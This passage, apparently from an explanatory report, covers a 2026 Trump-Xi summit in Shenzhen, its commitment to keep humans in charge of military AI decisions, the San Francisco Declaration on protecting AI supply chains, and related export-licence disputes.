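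Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new export rule took effect. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on basic safety measures without describing them. Bessent reported the clearest commitment, saying both leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He did not explain how either side would check this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to cooperate on security risks and keep AI under human control.

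At the regional summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed any global regulation that could control or restrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A treaty body with the power to inspect American data centres would be hard to reconcile with that position.

Days before the meeting in Shenzhen, the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration, a separate agreement in which the United States and nine partners promised to protect AI supply chains. VOA lists the partners as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and this could make chip records more complete. VOA's account mentions no joint registry or right of inspection, and its list of signatories doesn't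 include Taiwan, home of TSMC, or the Netherlands, home of ASML.

Trust is limited even among the countries that signed the declaration. Singapore signed it and, the same week, became one of the five countries that need licences under the new export rule. The United Arab Emirates also signed and faces a separate licence requirement, described in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). China's foreign ministry responded to the declaration by opposing closed and exclusive groups in AI.

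An incident channel could still be a first step. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, but they did not let each other inspect missile bases until after they signed a treaty in 1987. Chip controls were still in dispute, and Trump and Xi planned to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
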